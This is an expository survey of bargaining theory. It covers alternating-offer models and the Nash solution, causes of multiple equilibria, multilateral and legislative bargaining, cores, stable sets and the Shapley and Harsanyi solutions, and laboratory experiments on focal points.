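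The outcome also depends on the kind of impatience. Suppose each round costs an agent a fixed sum instead of a percentage. If both pay c dollars a round, the two indifference conditions become the same equation, x + y = 100 + c, where x and y are now in dollars. Like Edgeworth's two traders, the agents have one equation for two unknowns, so there are many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues note that if c is small enough, some of these equilibria have the agents refusing one or more offers before they agree. If the costs differ, the equations contradict each other and the outcome is extreme. When a round costs the first agent 1 dollar and the second 2 dollars, the first gets all 100 dollars. If the costs are reversed, the first gets 1 dollar.

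### Why frequent offers lead to the Nash solution

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game with Nash's axioms. In their analysis, agents may settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the talks will break down. The risk of breakdown is the simpler case for the division example, because the second agent's square-root utility describes its attitude to risk. Suppose that after every refusal the talks have a 10 percent chance of ending for good, leaving both agents with nothing.

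Let the first agent keep x dollars when it proposes and receive z dollars when the second proposes. The indifference equations are now

z = 0.9x
√(100 − x) = 0.9√(100 − z).

The solution is x = 70.11 and z = 63.10, so the first agent gets about 7 dollars more by going first. If the chance of breakdown is 1 percent, x is 67.00 and z is 66.33. As that chance shrinks toward zero, both numbers approach 66.67, the first agent's share under the Nash solution.

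The product of the payoffs explains the convergence. Moving from the first agent's proposal to the second's multiplies the first agent's payoff by 0.9 and divides the second's by 0.9, so the product stays at about 383. The two proposals therefore lie on opposite sides of the division with the largest product, and they approach it as the risk falls. Here too, both agents face the same proportional risk.

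If the agents are motivated by impatience instead, their payoffs must reflect their attitudes to delay, not risk. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution that gives more weight to the more patient agent. For example, if both agents value money at face value but the second discounts the future at twice the rate of the first, the first agent's share approaches two thirds.

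An agent's outside option is not always the right disagreement point. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars, both value money at face value and are equally patient, but the second can leave the talks for another deal worth 30 dollars. If we treated this deal as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would give the second agent 65 dollars. But in Rubinstein's game with frequent offers, the second agent already gets about 50 by staying, so the threat to leave for 30 is empty and the other deal makes no difference. If the other deal were worth 60 dollars, the first agent would have to match it, and the second would get exactly 60. Binmore and colleagues point out that economists who model wage negotiations commonly treat such outside options as the disagreement point. The Nash solution is then determinate, but it solves a different bargaining problem from the one the agents face.

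### Small changes that bring back many outcomes

In Rubinstein's model, the bargainers can divide the money as finely as they like. *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1990) shows that if there is a smallest coin, any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium as long as offers follow each other quickly enough.

Suppose the agents can divide the 100 dollars only into whole dollars, and the discount factor δ is 0.995. Both expect the second agent to get 70 dollars whoever proposes. If the first offers 69, the second refuses, because 70 dollars in the next round is worth 69.65 now. With smaller coins, the first could have offered 69.90, and the second would have accepted. Repeated small cuts like this rule out every division but one in Rubinstein's game. Here the smallest possible cut is one dollar, which is more than the 35 cents the second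 agent loses by waiting, so the threat to refuse is credible. The same reasoning supports any other division into whole dollars.

Van Damme and his co-authors also proved that in the opposite case, where the cost of a round stays fixed and the smallest coin shrinks toward zero, all the equilibrium payoffs approach Rubinstein's. Whether his result holds therefore depends on whether a round of delay costs less than the smallest coin. Binmore and colleagues judge that bargainers usually measure money more finely than their own impatience, in which case the result would hold. Their judgement seems doubtful if the only cost of waiting is lost interest. At 5 percent a year, it takes more than 17 hours to lose one cent on 100 dollars, and people who haggle face to face make offers much more often than that. It is more plausible if the goods are perishable or a factory is standing idle.

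Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer studied a different change in 1991. A union and a firm take turns proposing a wage, and after each refusal the union decides whether to strike. Suppose the firm earns 100 dollars a day before wages and pays workers 30 of that under the old contract. Neither side earns anything during a strike, but otherwise work continues at the old wage. One side makes an offer each day, and δ is 0.99.

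In one equilibrium the union never strikes. The firm has no reason to pay more than 30 dollars, and a strike wouldn't change this, so the union doesn't start one. In another equilibrium the union strikes after every refusal. Both sides then earn nothing while they disagree, as in Rubinstein's game, so they immediately settle on a wage close to 50. Striking costs the union a day's pay, but both sides expect that if it ever fails to strike, they will switch to the first equilibrium and the wage will stay at 30. The union prefers a day without pay followed by almost 50 dollars a day to staying at 30, so its threat is credible.

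With these two equilibria as punishments, a long strike can be an equilibrium too. Suppose both sides expect a ten-day strike and then a wage of 40 dollars. This is worth about 36 dollars a day from the start to the union and about 54 to the firm. If the union goes back to work or makes a serious proposal too early, both sides switch to the equilibrium without strikes, and the union gets 30. If the firm makes an early offer, they switch to the equilibrium in which the union always strikes, and the firm keeps about 50. So neither side gains by ending the strike early, although both would be better off if they agreed on 40 dollars on the first day. Hidden information can't explain the delay, because each side knows everything about the other.

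Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky argued in 1994 that, more generally, the power to destroy value can create many equilibria. An agent that can burn some of the money after a refusal can use this threat much as a union uses a strike. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the agents play an arbitrary game in every period without agreement and also found that there can be many equilibria.

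These extra equilibria with strikes depend on the agents reacting to the past. If a theorist allowed only stationary strategies, which ignore earlier rounds, the union could never make its threat credible and the wage would stay at 30 dollars. But Binmore and colleagues think this restriction is hard to justify. Suppose one agent's strategy is to offer an even split, but it has demanded 60 percent in every round so far. Under stationary strategies, the other agent must still expect an even split next. Theorists face the same choice when a third party joins. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find a wide range of outcomes for a seller and two buyers unless they restrict the strategies.

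Allowing agents to leave the negotiation can also bring back multiple equilibria, depending on when they may leave. In the earlier example, the second agent could leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Shaked changed the rule so that an agent can leave just after the other has refused, as when a caller makes a final offer and hangs up. The threat to leave is then credible in some equilibria but not in others.

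### Bargaining over prices

Agents who trade goods often propose a price and leave the quantity to the other side. *Is Bargaining over Prices Efficient?* (Dávila and Eeckhout, 2002) shows that the outcome can then be inefficient, even when the agents are very patient and agree immediately.

In their example there is one unit of each of two goods. Agent A starts with 0.9 of the first good and 0.3 of the second, and B starts with the rest. Each agent's payoff is the square root of the product of the amounts it holds. If the price of the first good in terms of the second is 1, both agents want the same trade. That trade is efficient and gives A a payoff of 0.6 and B 0.4.

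There is also an equilibrium in which A, who sells the first good, always proposes a price of 1.75 and B always proposes 1.33. A is indifferent between the two prices because B buys little at the higher one. If B accepts A's price, A ends up with 0.75 of the first good and 0.5625 of the second. If A accepts B's price, A can choose how much to sell, and ends up with 0.5625 of the first good and 0.75 of the second. The product of the two amounts is the same in both cases. B is indifferent for the same reason.

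When the agents are almost perfectly patient, neither has any reason to refuse the other's price. A gets about 0.65 and B about 0.33, although another trade would give B 0.35 without making A worse off. The outcome is inefficient because a proposer can't offer a price and a quantity together. The agents end up off the contract curve, although Edgeworth thought that two isolated traders would at least end up somewhere on it. Dávila and Eeckhout also show that if any equilibrium approaches the efficient trade at the price of 1, there must be an even number of such equilibria, so the outcome can be unique in the limit only if it is inefficient.

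### A simpler game

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, proposes a game in which each agent makes only one move, choosing how tough to be. A tougher agent gets a larger share if the talks succeed, but toughness also makes the talks more likely to fail.

In the simplest version, the agents choose toughness levels s and t. The talks fail with probability (s + t)/12, and otherwise the first agent gets the fraction s/(s + t) of the total. If both value money at face value, its expected payoff is

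s/(s + t) − s/12.

This is largest when t/(s + t)² = 1/12. The second agent's condition is s/(s + t)² = 1/12, so s and t must both be 3. The agents split the money evenly if they agree, but the talks fail half the time. The shares can't be unequal because the agent with the larger share would have more to lose from failure and so less reason to be tough. Rasmusen proves that the even split is the only equilibrium for a broad class of such games between identical agents, and shows that the chance of failure can be as small as one likes.

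In another version, failure only delays the talks by one round, and Rasmusen considers only stationary strategies. Patient agents are tougher because they lose less when a round fails. If each round of delay reduces the payoff's value by about 1 percent, the talks fail in about 91 percent of rounds, and each agent's expected payoff is only about 45 percent of the total.

Rasmusen acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why toughness brings a larger share, and this gap matters when the agents differ. With the payoffs of the division example, the simplest version of the model gives the first agent $58.58 if the talks succeed, compared with $66.67 in the Nash solution. Elsewhere Rasmusen assumes that an extra unit of toughness always moves the same amount of money, and under that assumption the first agent gets $66.67 in the same game. How much the second agent loses by disliking risk therefore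 depends on exactly how toughness turns into dollars, which the model leaves open.

### What determines the procedure?

The best evidence for the Nash solution in this literature is that two very different procedures lead to it: the smoothed demand game, and alternating offers with a small risk of breakdown. But both expose the bargainers to the same proportional risk of losing everything, and procedures without this feature can lead to other outcomes.

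For example, Hervé Moulin (1984) designed a procedure that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The agents bid for the right to propose first by naming probabilities, and the higher bidder proposes a division. If the other agent rejects it, that agent can make a counter-proposal. If the higher bidder accepts the counter-proposal, it takes effect with the probability that the higher bidder named. Otherwise both get nothing. Because an agent that rejects the first proposal can ask for everything, the higher bidder must concede a fraction of the other agent's ideal payoff equal to that probability. In the division example both agents bid 0.618, and the first gets 61.80 dollars. Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

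They also concede that real procedures are rarely as definite as the ones in these models. Their aim is to classify the institutions in which people negotiate and find a suitable solution for each. This can work when a court or a trading platform sets the rules before the parties meet. Without such an institution, the parties also have to settle who proposes first and whether a final offer is really final, and their interests conflict over these questions just as they did over the procedures for choosing a rule.

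## What changes when there are three or more bargainers?

Nash's axioms apply to any number of agents and select the agreement with the largest product of gains. Alternating offers lead two bargainers to this agreement, but with three agents they can end in any division of the money. Rasmusen notes that no model of negotiation among many agents has become standard. A third agent also makes coalitions possible, and if any two of the three can impose a deal on the other, it isn't clear that any agreement will last.

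### When everyone has to agree

Suppose a third agent joins the division example and, like the first, has a payoff equal to the dollars received. If the three get x, y and z dollars, the product of their payoffs is x·√y·z. This product is largest when one more dollar would raise each agent's payoff by the same proportion, so 1/x = 1/(2y) = 1/z. Since the shares add up to 100 dollars, the agents get 40, 20 and 40 dollars.

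If the third agent takes its 40 dollars and leaves, the others have 60 dollars to divide, and the Nash solution to that smaller problem is again 40 and 20. Economists call this property consistency. It does not hold for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives the three agents 41.42, 17.16 and 41.42 dollars but, once the third has left with its share, gives the second 22.38 dollars of the remainder. Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that only the Nash solution satisfies consistency, efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of the agents. Consistency can therefore replace Nash's disputed axiom about the independence of irrelevant options.

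Alternating offers give the Nash solution much less support with three or more bargainers than with two. Avner Shaked showed why in an unpublished example, and Herrero proved the same result in a 1985 thesis. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns proposing a division of 100 dollars, and both of the others must accept. All three value money at face value and have a discount factor of 0.9 per round. They all expect Ana to propose 10 dollars for herself, 10 for Ben and 80 for Cleo. If she instead proposes 40 for herself and 30 for each of the others, all three will from then on expect Ben to get the whole 100. Ben then refuses the 30 dollars, because 100 in the next round is worth 90 to him now. Ana ends up with nothing, so she does better to propose the division that everyone expected.

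The agents can sustain any other division in the same way. Whenever a proposer asks for more than expected, they switch to expecting that someone who was offered less than 50 dollars will get everything. There is always such a person, because the two others can't both get 50 if the proposer keeps anything. The new expectation is also credible. When Ben asks for all 100 dollars, Ana and Cleo gain nothing by refusing, since they expect him to get everything in the next round too. If Cleo asks for a share when her turn comes, the agents switch again, this time to expecting that Ana or Ben will get everything.

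Two agents can't do this, because the proposer can always get the other to accept by offering a little over 90 dollars. With Cleo as a third bargainer, Ana would have to offer that much to each of the others, and there isn't enough money for that. The same is true whenever the discount factor is at least one half.

Hans Haller pointed out in 1986 that even very impatient agents can fail to agree if they answer at the same moment. With a discount factor of 0.2, Ben and Cleo would each rather have 30 dollars now than 100 in the next round. But if each is sure that the other will refuse, neither loses anything by refusing. *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (Carvalho, 2015) uses Haller's idea to construct equilibria in which the agents agree on any given division in any given round. In another equilibrium they never agree, because every proposer asks for everything and nobody accepts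 less. These equilibria are weaker evidence of indeterminacy than Shaked's example, since the agents turn down good offers only because they think their votes don't matter. If Cleo answered after Ben had accepted, and expected nothing from further talks, she would take any positive sum.

### Ways to restore a single outcome

If strategies don't depend on earlier rounds, the agents can't reward Ben for refusing. Each agent then accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting for the next round. The agent who will propose next accepts 90 percent of what the current proposer keeps, and the remaining agent accepts 90 percent of that. The three get $36.90, $33.21 and $29.89, and their shares approach an even split as they become more patient.

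Banning memory has the same drawback as it did with two agents, who had to expect an even split from someone who had never offered one. Ken Binmore showed in 1986 that the same division follows from a milder assumption, that expectations about the future don't jump. In Shaked's example they do, because Ben's expected share rises from 10 dollars to 100 if Ana asks for 10.01 dollars instead of 10. Binmore's assumption is easier to accept than a ban on memory, but it also rules out some familiar behaviour, such as a union that tolerates a wage freeze but strikes over any cut.

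*Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano 1996) changes the procedure instead. The proposer offers each of the others a share, and anyone who accepts can leave with it at once. Those who refuse go on bargaining with the proposer over what is left. With three agents and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer, Ana, keeps 35.71 dollars and offers Ben and Cleo 32.14 each. If Cleo accepts and Ben refuses, Ben and Ana have 67.86 dollars left to divide by alternating offers. Ben proposes next and keeps 35.71, which is worth 32.14 now, so he can't gain by refusing.

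This is the only equilibrium. Cleo's money no longer depends on Ben's answer, and once she has left with her share, nobody can promise Ben the whole 100 dollars. The remaining two-agent problem has one solution. The procedure builds consistency into the negotiation, and Krishna and Serrano use this consistency to connect the procedure with the axiomatic theory.

The repair works only if agents who leave can take something with them. Maurya, in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, argues that it fails when the agents create the surplus only after all of them have agreed. A developer who needs three adjoining plots has nothing to share out until the last owner sells, and a firm that needs the consent of several unions is in the same position. Smaller changes also bring back many outcomes. Maurya (2015), in *Multilateral Bargaining with Discrete Surplus*, finds multiple and very wasteful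 equilibria when the surplus comes in indivisible units and the agents are patient. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, find multiple equilibria when each agent learns only its own share of the proposal.

The outcome also depends on who decides which agent leaves. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, agents meet in pairs, and one of each pair leaves with an agreed share while the other goes on to the next meeting. If the rules fix who leaves, there is one equilibrium, and it approaches the Nash solution as the agents become more patient. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol* lets the agents decide who leaves, and there are again multiple equilibria, including some that waste money however patient the agents are. Adding agents widens the range of shares that the first proposer can get.

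A deadline is another remedy. Rausser and Simon (1992), in *A noncooperative model of collective decision making*, let a lottery pick the proposer in each round and limit the number of rounds. In the last round, agents accept anything better than disagreement, which fixes what they will accept in the round before, and so on back to the start. If everyone has to consent, the equilibrium approaches a single agreement as the deadline moves further away, except in rare cases. Rausser and Simon point to the many deals that legislators and unions reach at the last minute. But the deadline has to be firm, because if the agents can always extend it, they are back in a negotiation without an end.

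### Coalitions that can always do better

Now suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide the 100 dollars by majority vote, so that any two of them can impose a division. If Ana and Ben agree to take 50 each, Cleo can offer Ana 60 and keep 40 for herself. Ben, who now has nothing, can then offer Cleo 50 and keep 50, leaving Ana with nothing.

Whatever the division, some pair can do better on its own. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its own members. For a division to be in the core here, every pair must already have at least 100 dollars between them. Adding up these conditions for the three pairs counts each person twice, so the three together would need at least 150 dollars. They have only 100 to divide, so the core is empty. Under unanimity, the core contains every division of the full 100 dollars, because no pair can do anything alone.

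Majority rule doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the three are choosing a budget, and their favourite amounts are 10, 20 and 50 dollars. If each likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite, any amount between 10 and 50 is efficient. But two of the three prefer 20 to anything lower, and two prefer it to anything higher, so only 20 is in the core, and coalitions make the outcome more determinate than unanimity would. In Rausser and Simon's model, a single policy can be a solution only if it is in the core. They find that majority rule has such a solution when the options lie on a line and the agents are averse to risk, but generally not when the agents are dividing money.

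Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory of coalitions in 1944, asked for less than the core does. One division dominates another if some coalition can impose it and all the coalition's members prefer it. A stable set is a set of divisions in which none dominates another, while every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it. In the majority game, the three even splits between two people form a stable set:

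(50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50).

Moving from one of these 50-50 splits to another benefits only one person, who can't impose the change alone. In any other division of the 100 dollars, at least two people have less than 50 and would both prefer to split the money equally between themselves.

The same game has infinitely many other stable sets. One of them gives Ana 20 dollars and includes every way of dividing the other 80 between Ben and Cleo. Any fixed share below 50 dollars would also work. Moving between divisions in this set leaves Ana's share unchanged and helps Ben or Cleo at the other's expense, so no two people both prefer the move. If a division outside the set gives Ana more than 20, Ben and Cleo can both do better by cutting her back to 20. If it gives her less, at least one of the others has 50 or less and will join her in return for a larger share. Since every division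 leaves someone with less than 50 dollars, every division belongs to some stable set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted each stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society might accept, but their theory doesn't determine which one it will accept.

They also wrote that the theory would need a fundamental change if some game turned out to have no stable set. In 1968 William Lucas found such a game, with ten agents. Each of five pairs can earn 1, some larger groups can earn 2, 3 or 4, and all ten together can earn 5. The game has a nonempty core. Since the majority game has stable sets but an empty core, neither a nonempty core nor a stable set guarantees the other.

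### Majority voting with rules

Specifying who proposes and when can again narrow down the outcome. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) begins its review of this literature with a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. In each round, one member of a legislature, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes how to divide a sum of money, and then the members vote. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise they play another round, in which the money is worth less.

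If the strategies are stationary, each of three members expects an average of 33.33 dollars before the lottery. With a discount factor of 0.9, a member will therefore vote for anything above 30 dollars. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers 30 dollars to one member, picked at random, keeps 70 and gives the third nothing. As the members become more patient, the proposer's share falls toward two thirds. The advantage of proposing first would disappear in Rubinstein's game, but it remains here because a member who refuses may be left out of the next majority. With 101 members, a patient proposer buys 50 votes at about one dollar each and keeps just over half of the money.

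Without the restriction to stationary strategies, almost any division is possible again. Baron and Ferejohn proved that with n members, where n is at least five, every division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor exceeds (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 for five members and approaches one half as the legislature grows. The punishments resemble Shaked's. If one of five members makes a greedy proposal, three of the other four can block it. The three with the lowest offers have at most 75 of the 100 dollars between them, so they gain by refusing if they expect to share all 100 in the next round. The proof doesn't cover three-member legislatures, where blocking a proposal takes both of the other members and the proposer may already have offered them almost everything.

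Rausser and Simon mention one argument for the stationary outcome. David Baron and Ehud Kalai found that it is the only outcome that meets a requirement of computational simplicity. The argument may be reasonable for a new committee, but it is less convincing for a parliament whose members have known each other for years and remember who left them out of past deals.

Even stationary strategies don't make the outcome determinate if each decision becomes the default for the next period. Many laws work this way, staying in force until the legislature changes them. *Existence and indeterminacy of Markovian equilibria in dynamic bargaining games* (Anesi and Duggan, 2018) studies a group of at least three members in which nobody has a veto. In each period a lottery picks a proposer, and if the vote fails, the previous policy continues. Members' strategies may depend on the current default but not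 on other past events.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 100 dollars a year in this way, and consider three divisions:

(60, 30, 10), (60, 20, 20) and (50, 30, 20).

Each person gets their higher amount in two of these divisions and their lower amount in the third. In the equilibrium, any of these divisions lasts forever once the members adopt it. From any other default, Ana would propose the first, Cleo the second and Ben the third. Suppose the default is (60, 30, 10) and Cleo proposes (65, 0, 35). Ana would gain 5 dollars this year. But if the proposal passes, there is a one in three chance that Ben will propose next year, and Ana would then get only 50 dollars a year from then on. If she is patient, she votes against Cleo's proposal. The members don't have to remember who deviated, because they make the same proposals from any default outside the three divisions.

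Three divisions with the same pattern can be found as close as one likes to any division that gives everyone something, so there is a continuum of equilibria. Anesi and Duggan prove a similar result for much more general policies if the members are patient enough and their interests differ in enough directions. In a companion paper they obtain a continuum in which the lasting outcomes are efficient, so discarding wasteful equilibria doesn't remove the problem. Their construction doesn't work for the budget example, where the options lie along one line. They warn that economists who study one convenient equilibrium may be learning about their choice of equilibrium instead of about legislatures.

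### Harsanyi's general solution

John Harsanyi tried to unify much of this theory in 1963 by combining the Nash solution with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had derived from axioms ten years earlier. Shapley assumed that agents can pay each other in money that everyone values at the same rate. His axioms require the agents to share out everything they can earn, and agents in the same position to get the same amount. An agent who adds nothing to any group must get nothing, and if two separate games are combined, each agent's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. The only rule that satisfies all of these axioms gives each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join the group in a random order.

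For example, Ana owns a painting that is worth nothing to her. Ben would pay up to 200 dollars for it and Cleo up to 100.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 116.67 | 66.67 | 16.67 |

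Other theories treat Cleo differently. In the core, Ben buys the painting for some price between 100 and 200 dollars, and Cleo gets nothing. If Cleo's bid is only an outside option for Ana, it doesn't change the outcome, because Ana and Ben would have settled on 100 dollars without it.

Harsanyi explained the Shapley value as a series of bargains. Every coalition pays each of its members an equal dividend, and an agent's final payoff is the sum of its dividends. Ana and Ben can earn 200 dollars together, so each gets 100 from that pair. Ana and Cleo can earn 100 together, so each gets 50. These dividends add up to 300 dollars, but Ana can sell the painting only once, so all three together can earn only 200. The coalition of all three therefore takes back 100, or 33.33 from each. That leaves Ana with 116.67 dollars, Ben with 66.67 and Cleo with 16.67, as in the table.

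If the agents can't pay each other in a common currency, Harsanyi looks for a scale for each agent's payoffs on which the agents choose the outcome with the largest total and every coalition gives its members equal dividends. In the original division example, multiplying the second agent's payoffs by 11.55 achieves this. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which gave the first agent $9.51 and $99.75 on the original scale, now both give it $66.67. This is the Nash solution, so Nash's rule and Shapley's are special cases of Harsanyi's.

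His solution depends on what each coalition could get if talks failed, which in turn depends on what the agents outside it would do. Harsanyi assumes that the outsiders act together as one opposing coalition, and that both sides announce binding threats. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 dollars each and nothing to trade, but Ana can destroy 60 of Ben's dollars at a cost of 20 to herself. This would leave her with 80 and Ben with 40. Avoiding it saves them 80 dollars in total. If they split that equally, she ends up with 120 and he ends up with 80, so Ben pays her 20 dollars not to carry out the threat. Harsanyi's answer requires that she can't back down, because if she could, subgame perfection implies that Ben should refuse to pay, since carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off.

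Equal dividends are also a strong assumption, because they apply even to coalitions that never form. In the majority game they give each person 33.33 dollars, but any two people could overturn that division by leaving out the third. The even split makes more sense as an average than as an agreement. In Baron and Ferejohn's stationary equilibrium, each of three members also expects 33.33 dollars before the lottery, although no proposer ever offers an even split.

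Harsanyi's rule is one of several that extend the Nash and Shapley rules to all games. Shapley proposed another in 1969, and Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third in 1992. All three agree with the Nash and Shapley rules in the cases those rules cover, but they can differ elsewhere, and Harsanyi's conditions can have more than one solution. *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* (Gomes, 1999) models a procedure in which three players make offers and coalitions keep negotiating while there are gains to be had. The procedure has a unique stationary outcome, which is the Nash solution when only the full group can achieve anything. But that uniqueness again depends on assuming that players ignore how earlier offers turned out.

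## Which agreements do people reach, and does convention settle what theory leaves open?

People often agree easily where theory leaves the outcome open. Strangers dividing a sum of money usually split it evenly, although every other division is also an equilibrium of the Nash demand game. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people find such agreements through features of the situation that don't appear in its payoffs. Experiments since the 1970s support him and contradict one of Nash's axioms. But if two agreements stand out and each favours a different side, people are more likely to fail to agree.

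### Agreements that stand out

Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Thirty-six said heads, though tails would have worked just as well. Schelling called such outcomes focal points. Each person chooses a focal point because they expect the other to choose it too, since it stands out, for instance by being first, familiar or a round number.

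Unlike the partners in these puzzles, bargainers want different things, but a focal point can still help them. The payoffs in the scheduling game are symmetric, so they give no reason to favour slot 1 over slot 2. The labels might, since 1 comes first. If this makes the second assistant confident that the first will name slot 1, its best choice is to name slot 1 too. It may consider this unfair, but it would probably get nothing by holding out for slot 2.

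In the division example, the obvious focal point is an even split of the money. Its payoffs, 50 and 7.07, don't stand out, and none of the four rules in the earlier table selects it. So if people choose it, a theory based only on payoffs can't explain why. Experimenters can test such theories by keeping the payoffs the same and changing something else.

### Chips, cents and lottery tickets

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained face to face in pairs. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide, and all ten split it evenly. Another ten pairs did the same task, but one person in each pair could receive at most 60 cents. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give that person only 37.5 cents, because it takes that person's lower maximum into account. All ten pairs again split the dollar evenly, as Nash's independence axiom requires.

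The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent to the other. If payoffs are amounts of money, this just multiplies one player's payoffs in the first test by 1.2 and the other's by 0.6. Scale invariance therefore requires 30 chips each, which would have paid 60 and 30 cents. Instead, all ten pairs gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so each earned 40 cents.

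The unanimity is striking, but the sums were small and the students sat across a table from each other, which makes it harder to ask for more than half. Nydegger and Owen also had to assume that money measures utility. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment from 1979 that avoids both the face-to-face bargaining and the assumption about money. Students bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and they divided lottery tickets. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning their own prize and otherwise won nothing. With only two possible results for each player, attitudes to risk can't matter, and a player's payoff in Nash's sense is their share of the tickets. The Nash solution is therefore an even split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

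Each of the 38 players played four games against different opponents. In some games both prizes were $1, and in others the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second's was $3.75. One game of each kind limited the second player to 60 percent of the tickets. The table shows the first player's average share minus the second's, in percentage points.

| | $1 and $1 | $1 and $1, with limit | $1.25 and $3.75 | $1.25 and $3.75, with limit |
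|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal expected winnings | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Players who knew both prizes | 0.0 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Players who knew only their own prize | 0.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly. When players knew that their prizes were unequal, the one with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that these agreements clustered around two focal points: an even split of the tickets, and a 75–25 split that would equalise expected winnings. The averages in the table fall between the two.

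Roth first thought that a more detailed model of players' strategies might explain the difference, since players who know more can say more. In 1981 he, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this by telling players each other's prizes in units of an artificial commodity. This information allowed the same strategies as information about dollars, but it didn't affect the agreements in the same way. Players seem to have accepted a difference in dollars, but not in artificial units, as a legitimate argument for a larger share.

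Roth and Malouf found in a further experiment that Nash's theory can fail even when people don't know what the other side stands to earn. In this experiment, 92 students played 184 games for chips. In half of the games, they could agree on any x chips for the first player and y for the second as long as x + 2y was at most 150, so each extra chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. Both players could see this. The Nash solution gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, but students who didn't know what the other's chips were worth tended to take about 50 each. Equal numbers of chips had become the focal point, which violates scale invariance just as equal money does. When the students knew that one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's, most agreements fell between equal chips and equal money.

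People rarely insist on equality when it only wastes money. In another of Roth and Malouf's games, both players had the same prizes, but one could have up to 60 percent of the tickets and the other up to 30, and neither share reduced the other. The egalitarian rule would give each player 30 percent, but in 17 of 19 trials the players agreed on 60 and 30. In other experiments with free-form bargaining, however, some pairs have split money equally even though one player would have received more by refusing to agree.

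Differences in attitudes to risk are decisive in Nash's theory, but their measured effect is modest. In 1985 Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker measured how much students disliked risk, then had the more cautious ones bargain with the less cautious. The agreements moved in the direction the theory predicts, but Roth reports that the effect was smaller than some of the focal-point effects in the earlier experiments. Prizes were typically only 4 to 16 dollars, so attitudes to risk might matter more when the stakes are higher.

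### When two focal points compete

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) looked more closely at whose knowledge of the prizes affects the agreement. Two players again divided lottery tickets, with one player able to win $20 and the other $5. The experimenters varied which players knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on.

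When the $5 player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around an even split of the tickets. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared around giving that player 80 percent of the tickets, which makes the two players' expected winnings equal. The second cluster appeared whether or not the $20 player knew both prizes, so it depended on whether the $5 player, who stood to gain from arguing for equal expected winnings, knew enough to make that argument.

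Players who made this argument risked ending with no agreement. Talks failed most often, in 33 percent of cases, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player didn't, and the $5 player was unaware of this. The $5 player could then mistake a $20 player's honest doubt that the other prize was so small for a bargaining trick. Roth found that without common knowledge, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but more often failed to agree, and their average winnings stayed about the same. They therefore seem to have weighed the risk of failure much as a game theorist would expect, rather than simply being stubborn, although theory hadn't predicted the claim they were making. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) still called the questions that these experiments raise for bargaining theory unresolved.

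Failure was much rarer in the chip experiment, where 4 percent of games ended without agreement. In the game with limits of 60 and 30 percent, which had one efficient outcome, all 19 trials ended in agreement. In a similar game, the players could share up to 90 percent of the tickets and one of them could have no more than 40 percent, so there were many efficient outcomes. Four of that game's 19 trials ended without agreement. These samples are small, but one would expect this difference if competing claims cause the failures.

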